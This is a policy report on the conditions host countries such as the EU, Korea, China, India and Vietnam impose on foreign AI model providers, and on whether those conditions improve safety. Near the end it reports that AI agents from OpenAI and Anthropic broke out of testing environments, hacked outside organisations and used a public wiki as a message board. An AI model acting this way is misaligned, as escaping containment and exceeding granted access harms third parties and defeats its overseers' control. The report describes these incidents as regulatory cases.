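# National market-access conditions on foreign AI model providers and their effect on safety

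## What host countries can ask of foreign AI providers

A market-access condition is something a company must do, or not do, to be allowed to offer a product in a country. Governments have long set such conditions for medicines and cars, and in the past few years they have begun to set them for general-purpose AI models. These large models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A government elsewhere that worries about what these models can do has no jurisdiction over the companies' engineers and computers. Its main leverage is that the companies want to sell to its people.

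A host country is one where a model is offered but its provider is not based. The EU counts as one host because it makes its AI rules as a bloc. The home country is where the provider is based, and its authorities have direct legal power over the company. A company's registered address does not always determine its home country. ORF Middle East, a think tank, interpreted one of Beijing's recent moves as a signal that a company cannot take a China-developed model out of Chinese regulators' reach by restructuring through Singapore.

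The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission uses the word the same way in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law. A provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whether by download, through a cloud service, inside an app or through an interface that other software can call. Under the guidelines, a local firm that adapts a foreign model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This seldom happens, so the duties usually stay with the company abroad.

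A model also differs from a system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, treats a model's parameters (the numerical values that training produces) as fixed after training, while a system adds the components needed to operate the model. A hospital's triage assistant is a system, and the model inside it may also run a bank's chat window. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this distinction determines who bears a duty. Obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can reach the hospital or the firm that assembled the product. A host government can easily find the hospital, but training determines what the model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those capabilities.

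### What the host has to bargain with

Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of frontier models, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They set the frontier at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training computation, a threshold taken from a Californian statute, and apply it to published estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases, since Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there but below that threshold. Earlier writers had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws would put some of the heaviest duties on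 providers. "Host country" is a broader term that also covers the United States when a Chinese company offers a model there.

About a third of the 2025 revenue of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's listing documents. This revenue is large, but it is spread across every foreign market, so most host countries can threaten only a small part of it. Roughly 47% of Anthropic's sales also ran through distributors such as Amazon and Google, so a host may find that the firm selling the model to its citizens is a cloud company with a local office.

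Governments also want things other than safety in return for market access. Chatham House, the London institute, lists market access among the assets that middle powers aligned with a superpower can use to secure infrastructure investment. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that such leverage may work only once, because providers then diversify away from the country that used it. A host that uses its leverage to get a data centre may therefore have little left to secure a safety test. The Stanford paper also observes that debates about AI sovereignty centre mostly on dependency and rarely on catastrophic risks.

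Host countries depend on foreign AI providers. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an unacceptable security deficit, since more advanced models help both attackers and defenders. On this view, a condition that drives the best models away could leave the host less safe than no condition. Running the model on local machines does not remove the dependency. Lawfare notes that countries importing American AI decide how to configure systems and which rules govern their use, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or control. The home government can also cut off supply. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

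### Six kinds of condition

Conditions differ in what they demand and in whom they reach.

| Condition | What the provider must do | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Local presence | Open an office, or appoint a local representative who answers to the authorities | Foreign firms only |
| Prior approval | Obtain a licence, registration or certificate before launch | Usually all firms |
| Disclosure | Give documents to authorities, business customers or the public | Usually all firms |
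| Testing | Evaluate the model, or let an authority evaluate it | Usually all firms, often above a size threshold |
| Local data storage | Keep or process certain data on computers inside the country | All firms on paper, mostly foreign firms in effect |
| Removal of features | Disable a function or refuse a particular use | Usually all firms |

The EU's AI Act combines several of these conditions. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and give information about their models to the firms that build on them. A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from these three duties, but every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary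 of the training content. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations of training computation. Providers of these models must run evaluations, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They do not need a licence to launch, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. They may argue that their model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

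The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, comes closer to requiring prior approval. Schwab and colleagues record two rules there that prohibit commercial deployment unless the operator meets certain conditions, and both rules depend on third-party certification. The AI Act bans some uses outright, including sorting people by political opinions inferred from their biometric data, so a company whose product did this would have to remove that feature in Europe.

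Only the duty to appoint a representative explicitly singles out foreign providers, but the other conditions can do so in practice. Korea's 2026 decree applies, regardless of the developer's nationality, to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. Yet on the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, no company headquartered in Korea had trained a model that large by July 2026, so at that date the decree could cover only foreign models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a European developer could more easily cross it too. Local data storage requirements can also weigh more heavily on foreign providers, because a domestic firm may already keep its data in the country, while a foreign one has to build or rent storage there.

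Whether a rule that falls mostly on foreign providers is discriminatory is partly a question of trade law. Aaronson observes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that governments discriminate among foreign firms with or without direct intent, for instance when they require local content in the AI supply chain. The uneven effect matters less for safety than it might seem, because a rule aimed at the riskiest models will fall on foreign providers if those models all come from abroad.

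### Three levels of safety compliance

A provider can meet a condition without changing its model. Compliance can take place at three levels, illustrated here by a model that could help with cyberattacks because it can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them.

At the documentary level, the provider produces records or disclosures but changes nothing else, including the model. For example, the host's regulator receives a risk report describing which tests the company ran, how far the model got in them, and what safeguards surround it. The regulator can then use this information to warn hospitals and power companies.

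At the product level, the provider puts safeguards around the model, and these can differ by country. The provider might block requests for attack code from users in the host country, or give access only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic limited GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, respectively, to vetted customers. These are two of the "trusted-access" releases recorded in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. A filter that covers only users in the host country does not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack that country's hospitals. Against harm that crosses borders, such a filter mostly protects people in other countries. It works much better where the victim is the user, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a teenager.

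At the model level, the provider changes how it trains, tests or secures the model. It may train the model to refuse such requests, leave attack material out of the training data, or guard the parameters so that nobody can steal them and run an unfiltered copy. These measures normally apply wherever the model is offered, so one host country's condition can also protect people in countries that set none. But if Leicht is right that stronger models help defenders too, removing a model's hacking skill also makes it less useful to the people patching the hospital's software.

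Commentators disagree about which of these levels the EU's rules reach. In the review by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph (2026) argues that the trained model can stay identical across markets while only the paperwork varies. Christoph allows a possible exception for frontier models, where the duty to reduce risks may eventually force changes to the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code by which providers can show that they meet the Act, operate on the model throughout. In Iradukunda's view, signatories will apply these measures everywhere because customising a model for each market costs too much.

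The levels also overlap. A testing requirement begins as paperwork, but a bad result may lead the company to retrain its model. Effects are hard to attribute too, because developers test and secure their models for their own reasons and under pressure at home. A change in training is an effect of the host country's condition only if the company would not have made it anyway, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it would have.

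### Four responses

A provider facing a condition can comply everywhere, comply only in that country, delay launching there or leave the market, or ignore the rule. Its choice depends largely on whether the requirement is divisible, meaning that the provider can cheaply meet it in one country without meeting it in others.

A provider can comply with a rule everywhere by changing only its documents, without making its models safer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, changed the wording of privacy policies well beyond Europe. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), providers of language models still follow the GDPR's terminology. Only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are a poor place to look for safety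 testing, so this finding is weak evidence of the Act's effect on models, but it does show that providers in many countries can adopt a rule's terminology without having to change a model.

A provider can comply in the host country alone by giving the country's regulator fuller documentation, adding a filter for local users, or geoblocking a feature, which means disabling it only for people in that country.

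There is better evidence on release delays than on most of this subject. GovAI examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law as it applies to training on personal data. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the gap between them probably has less to do with the text of the laws than with two factors GovAI points to, the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower clarification of how the rules apply to these models. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused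 any delays, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots in WhatsApp and Instagram reached Europe 18 months after their American launch. The motives for such delays are hard to establish. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers suspected the companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Whatever the reason, withholding a model keeps it from users in the host country but does not stop an attacker abroad who has it from using it.

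Companies lose least by ignoring the rule if they have no staff or assets in the country, or if they publish their models for anyone to download, since blocking a website does not recall the copies. The answer is enforcement, which the EU has taken furthest. Its rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU could be fined 30% of a year's sales there. Companies that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

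Few other host countries could credibly make a threat of that size, and even a credible threat may only get them the same model with better documentation. For each kind of condition, the report therefore needs to explain which of the four responses it tends to produce and at which level, if any, safety changes as a result.

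## Local representatives and prior approval

Before a model reaches its first user in a host country, the provider may have to appoint a local representative who answers to the authorities, or wait for official approval. Appointing a representative costs a large company very little, but an approval requirement can keep it out of the country altogether.

### The EU's representative

EU law required foreign firms to appoint representatives well before it dealt with AI. Friedl (2025) finds the duty in the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the rules on medical devices, among others. The AI Act extends it to non-EU providers of general-purpose models and of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

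Article 54 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative by written mandate. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply the information needed to show compliance and cooperate in any action on the model, even where another firm has built the model into its own product. Officials may address the representative instead of, or as well as, the provider.

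The article requires the representative to verify that the provider has done its work. This is a narrower duty than the one in the plain-language summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act. That summary describes the representative as responsible for ensuring that the model meets all EU rules. The representative depends on the provider for nearly all its information. The provider must enable the representative to carry out its tasks, but also chooses and pays it.

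The article gives the representative one serious duty. If it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. The words "has reason to consider" mean that a representative cannot avoid this duty by not looking for breaches. A provider that loses its representative this way needs a new one before it can lawfully launch another model. The AI Office also gets a warning from someone who has read the provider's documentation, though I don't expect many such warnings.

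A law firm serving as a provider's representative loses the client if it reports the provider. Few law firms employ anyone who could tell a weak test for cyberattack capability from a strong one, so a representative is more likely to notice a missing document than a bad evaluation.

The open-source exemption applies only if the provider also publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, and it excludes models with systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a small model on these terms therefore needs no representative in Europe, but one that publishes a model near the frontier does. The duty thus covers the most dangerous models, but a laboratory that publishes one may have no European office or revenue to lose if it does not comply. After the July 2026 amendments, the Act still covers providers whether or not they are established in the Union, as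 the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Korea's representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its Article 36 sets a similar duty with a different trigger. The EU looks at the type of model, and Korea looks mainly at the size of the company. A foreign AI business with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any one of four tests, which 정 and 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a legal column, set out:

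- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year (roughly $700 million);
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine under the Act, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, describes as a fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

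The law converts foreign revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a change in that rate alone can bring a company under the duty.

The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the most computation-heavy systems. It asks the science ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", a category for uses such as hiring, medical devices and energy supply. It supports the safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the breach counts as the provider's own.

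Two of these tasks currently apply to few uses of AI. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026), a law review article, describes how the ministry narrowed the high-impact category through its guidelines, and cites the ministry's view that few uses other than highly automated cars now qualify. The remaining task, delivering the results of developers' safety work to the ministry, matters more for dangerous capabilities. A separate article of the Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. Developers do this work at their headquarters.

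*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that revenue and user numbers are poor measures of risk. It proposes dropping those thresholds and applying stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the provider is foreign or Korean. The criticism is fair for a large foreign firm with a harmless product, because its representative would have almost nothing to do. But whether a system counts as high-impact depends on where it is used, so a model that could help someone attack a power grid might escape the stricter oversight if it isn't used to run a grid.

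A ministry official told the DigitalToday reporter Son that the duty to appoint a local representative already applies in Korea. Korea is not yet imposing fines for failing to appoint one, however. The ministry has generally deferred investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life. In October 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), an article on Amazon's cloud business, still described the first year as one of guidance rather than punishment.

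By 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the companies that had appointed and registered a representative, according to 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Google had applied and was correcting its filing, and OpenAI had not finished the process. People in the industry told the reporter that the companies already had working contacts with the ministry and saw no urgency, and that some were waiting for the outcome of a bill to amend the rule. The official who spoke to Son gave another reason for the delay: the companies worried less about penalties than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

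It is also unclear whether the rule covers foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary, such as OpenAI. The Act refers to businesses without an address or office in Korea. A ministry official said the criterion is who actually runs the service, so a company may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs it. The government has commissioned a study to settle the criteria.

Korea's privacy law has its own representative rule, with a firmer timetable than the AI Act's. An amendment in force since October 2025 requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its representative. Before the amendment took effect, the privacy regulator found 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had appointed a law firm or another separate company instead. They had until 2 April 2026 to change. Son reports that OpenAI updated its Korean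 privacy policy on 1 April. In August, it had still not completed its AI Act filing. The privacy rule was also clearer about whom to appoint, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

When the deferral ends, the fine will be 20 million won, about $15,000. 정 and 이 note that it is the same for a first violation as for a third, which they consider strict because a company cannot count on a light first penalty. But for a company that just meets the trillion-won threshold, the fine is 0.002% of annual revenue. The ministry's corrective and suspension orders are a more serious threat where they apply.

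From 21 January 2027, Korea's consumer law will also require large foreign online businesses to appoint a local representative. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies affected. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has promised to immediately investigate companies that fail to comply. OpenAI will then be subject to three Korean representative rules, each with a different authority, its own criteria for who must appoint a representative, and its own duties for that representative. One subsidiary may be able to fill all three roles. Only one of the rules concerns the risks of advanced models.

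### What a representative adds: Brazil and X

A country can block a foreign company's service when the company has no local representative, as Brazil did with the social network X in 2024. That August, X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute with Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice who had ordered it to block accounts under investigation for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X said he had threatened to arrest its representative. On 28 August, Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative. On 30 August, he ordered internet providers to block X across the country until it obeyed the earlier orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. He also set a daily fine of 50,000 reais for anyone using a virtual private network to get round the block. A panel of the court upheld the suspension on 2 September.

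The block lasted just under six weeks, until 8 October. In that time the court took about 18 million reais from the frozen bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled. X then blocked the disputed user accounts, paid the remaining fines and reappointed its former representative.

The representative did little to bring about this outcome. The court had managed to reach X without one, and the pressure came from frozen money and lost users. The requirement did make a breach easier to establish, because a judge could confirm that X had no representative without deciding whether each disputed account was lawful. It also gave the court someone to deal with afterwards. A host country with a large market could use the same kind of pressure to obtain a frontier developer's test results. The Brazilian court used it to change what people in Brazil could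 read on X, and the service elsewhere changed little.

### The hostage objection

The main objection to local representatives is that a government can threaten them to force a company to comply, as in X's account of the threatened arrest. Critics usually cite Russia, where a 2021 law required large foreign internet companies to open offices. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Critics fear that an AI provider with staff in such a country could face similar pressure to suppress answers about a politician or hand over users' conversations.

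Defenders reply that much depends on how the law defines the role. Article 54 allows a company to serve as representative, limits the tasks to documents and cooperation, and gives the representative no control over the model. Korea's rule holds the provider liable for the representative's breaches. Independent courts also help. A government willing to arrest people for a company's decisions can usually arrest another local employee, such as a sales manager, so the absence of a representative rule protects only companies with no local staff.

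This reply works better for the EU than for countries with weak courts, and even in the EU it has a drawback. An outside law firm is harder to intimidate than an employee, but it knows less about the model. Korea's pending bill would give priority to local subsidiaries and require a named contact who is always reachable, which would make the channel more useful to the ministry but leave local staff more exposed to intimidation. Anthropic's arrangement may be a compromise. Son reports that the company named its Korean subsidiary as representative, which gives the ministry a local address, but named a legal executive at its American headquarters as the responsible person.

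### Prior approval in China, India and Vietnam

A prior approval rule lets authorities refuse a launch, which is a stronger power than having a local representative to question. So far governments have used approval rules mostly to control content or particular uses of AI. The EU and Korea, whose rules do address dangerous capabilities, let providers launch without prior approval.

China has the most developed system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or companies' internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials test the model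 and the provider normally waits for them to accept the filing before launching.

A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 shows what the assessment examines. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", a category that covers subversion, separatism and damage to the national image as well as terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern individual rights, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and two concern unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

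By this count, about a quarter of the listed risks concern political and public-order content, and none specifically concerns whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A general clause directs providers to watch for malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no test or pass mark for them. The count understates how much of the list concerns speech, since many of the other categories also cover what a model may say. Some of that speech, including incitement to violence and leaks of personal data, is harmful by most standards.

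The Chinese rules cover training as well as paperwork. If more than 5% of a sample from a data source is illegal or harmful content, the provider should not train on that source. A government with a large enough market can therefore make demands about how models are trained. However, the companies that meet these demands are overwhelmingly Chinese, so China is acting as their home regulator, and their compliance is weak evidence of what a foreign provider would do.

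Foreign providers have mostly stayed out of China. The Measures allow the Cyberspace Administration to have non-compliant services from abroad blocked, and the 2024 standard required companies that build on someone else's model to choose one that had completed the filing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots to the public in mainland China, partly because of the Chinese rules and partly because of their own restrictions. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies under majority Chinese ownership. Apple kept its market by switching to a Chinese company's models. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones sold in China would use Alibaba's models.

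India tried prior approval for two weeks in March 2024. On 1 March, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It also told platforms to prevent unlawful content, bias and threats to the electoral process, but it included no test for dangerous capabilities and no criteria for judging whether a model was reliable. Startups and investors protested, a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing duty. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users that the output might be unreliable, a request providers could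 meet by adding a line of text to the screen.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence requires a narrower form of approval. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the science ministry of high- and medium-risk systems before use. Only high-risk systems on a government list need a certificate before use. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in Vietnam, and if the system needs a certificate, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Systems already operating when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

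Vietnam classifies a system by the harm it could do to life, health, rights or national security in the setting where people use it. Political speech is a much smaller part of this review than of China's, although other Vietnamese laws heavily restrict online content. The review could identify an unsafe diagnostic tool before it reaches a hospital. The authorities would apply the same scrutiny to a general-purpose model that can write attack code only if they treated that ability as a high risk in itself, and they would then need evaluators able to measure it.

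## Disclosure, testing and inspection duties in the EU and elsewhere

The EU does not require approval before launch, so its control over foreign models depends on documents, tests and inspection. The Commission sent formal questions to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

The first test of whether the duties apply is a model's size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of training corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules may exclude a larger model that lacks general abilities or cover a smaller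 one that has them.

Article 53 requires the provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the authorities and covers the model's architecture, training process and training data, as well as the computing power and energy used in training. The provider keeps this set and hands it over only on request, so the AI Office may never read most of these files. The second is for firms that build products on the model, and the provider must supply it without being asked. It covers the model's intended tasks, the uses the provider permits, the technical requirements for integrating the model, and the origin of the training data.

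A provider can meet nearly all of Article 53 through documentation. The copyright policy is a partial exception, because the provider must identify and respect the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works. This duty can change what the provider collects for training, but it has little to do with safety.

A provider can dispute the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects its arguments, the extra duties still apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that matches the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its independent scientific panel. Without that power, a developer could avoid these duties by achieving frontier abilities with less computation.

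Article 55, which contains these extra duties, requires the provider to test the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The provider must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release and use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and its security measures must cover the physical infrastructure that holds the model. The duties to reduce risks and to secure the model are the most likely to change how a company works, because paperwork alone cannot satisfy them. But the Act sets no pass mark for the tests, and Schwab and colleagues point out that it does not require an outside tester.

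### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out how it will assess a model's risks and how much risk it will accept. It must examine four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, and must not go ahead if the risk is too high by the company's own criteria. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it searches for qualified ones and finds none, or its model is similar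 to an earlier safe one.

The Code also includes human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This is arguably the most useful kind of test for weapons risks, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found uplift testing in only one other document, a British description of methods.

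These model-level measures are demanding but have modest legal force. Only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments to the Act also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the Code binds only those who sign it.

Until August 2026, the AI Office gave signatories some leniency in return, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. It also forgoes the legal certainty that signing provides, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

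In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In September 2026 Meta was still not on the list of signatories, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. All three have published many models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it has been released this way. The Code therefore covers most of the leading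 American developers that keep their models on their own servers, but not several developers that release theirs. The AI Act still applies to all of them if they offer their models in the EU.

### The enforcement ladder

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office rather than national regulators, and it has a series of increasingly severe powers to do so.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
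|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance | At any point, with or without prior talks |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access through an interface or to the source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | Require the provider to reduce a risk | When an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
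| Restriction or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaches, misleading answers or refusal of access |

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model raised the concern. Worrying written answers are not enough. The Commission must examine the model and find the problem itself, or have independent experts do so on its behalf, which a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* allows. It therefore needs technical staff as much as legal authority to demand safer models.

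Before requiring anything under Article 93, the AI Office will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission may then make these commitments binding (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Negotiated commitments could well be the most common outcome, since they let both sides avoid a dispute over a recall.

A company can also be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, even if its model breaks no other rule. For small companies, the fixed sum matters more than the percentage, because €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30%.

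### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler founded a firm that represents foreign providers in the EU, and so has both first-hand knowledge of the process and an interest in companies taking it seriously.

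The requests went to more than 30 providers. One set covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, adds that most recipients were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of testing environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki.

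Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Article 55 sets no specific deadline, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the report was late, though the Code does set deadlines for its signatories. On 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

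The Commission then moved to formal questions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

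The Commission asked the companies for more information in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question matters beyond the incidents because even well-documented evaluations are less useful if a company can no longer follow what its model is doing.

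OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. By early December, four months in, the Commission had used only the lowest of its powers. It was still assessing the answers, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

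The requests clearly increased disclosure. The EU obtained an incident report and written answers that it would probably not have got voluntarily, since it had already found the voluntary documents inadequate. Coverage of the requests mentions no new safeguards for European users or restrictions on models. The companies may well have tightened their testing environments, but they had strong reasons of their own to do so after accidentally hacking other organisations, and their replies are not public.

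A change in how a laboratory isolates its tests would still be valuable, because it would protect the next organisation in Hugging Face's position, wherever it was based. If the November questions led OpenAI or Anthropic to isolate their tests even slightly better, those questions did more for safety than any of the files under Article 53.

### Models used only inside a company

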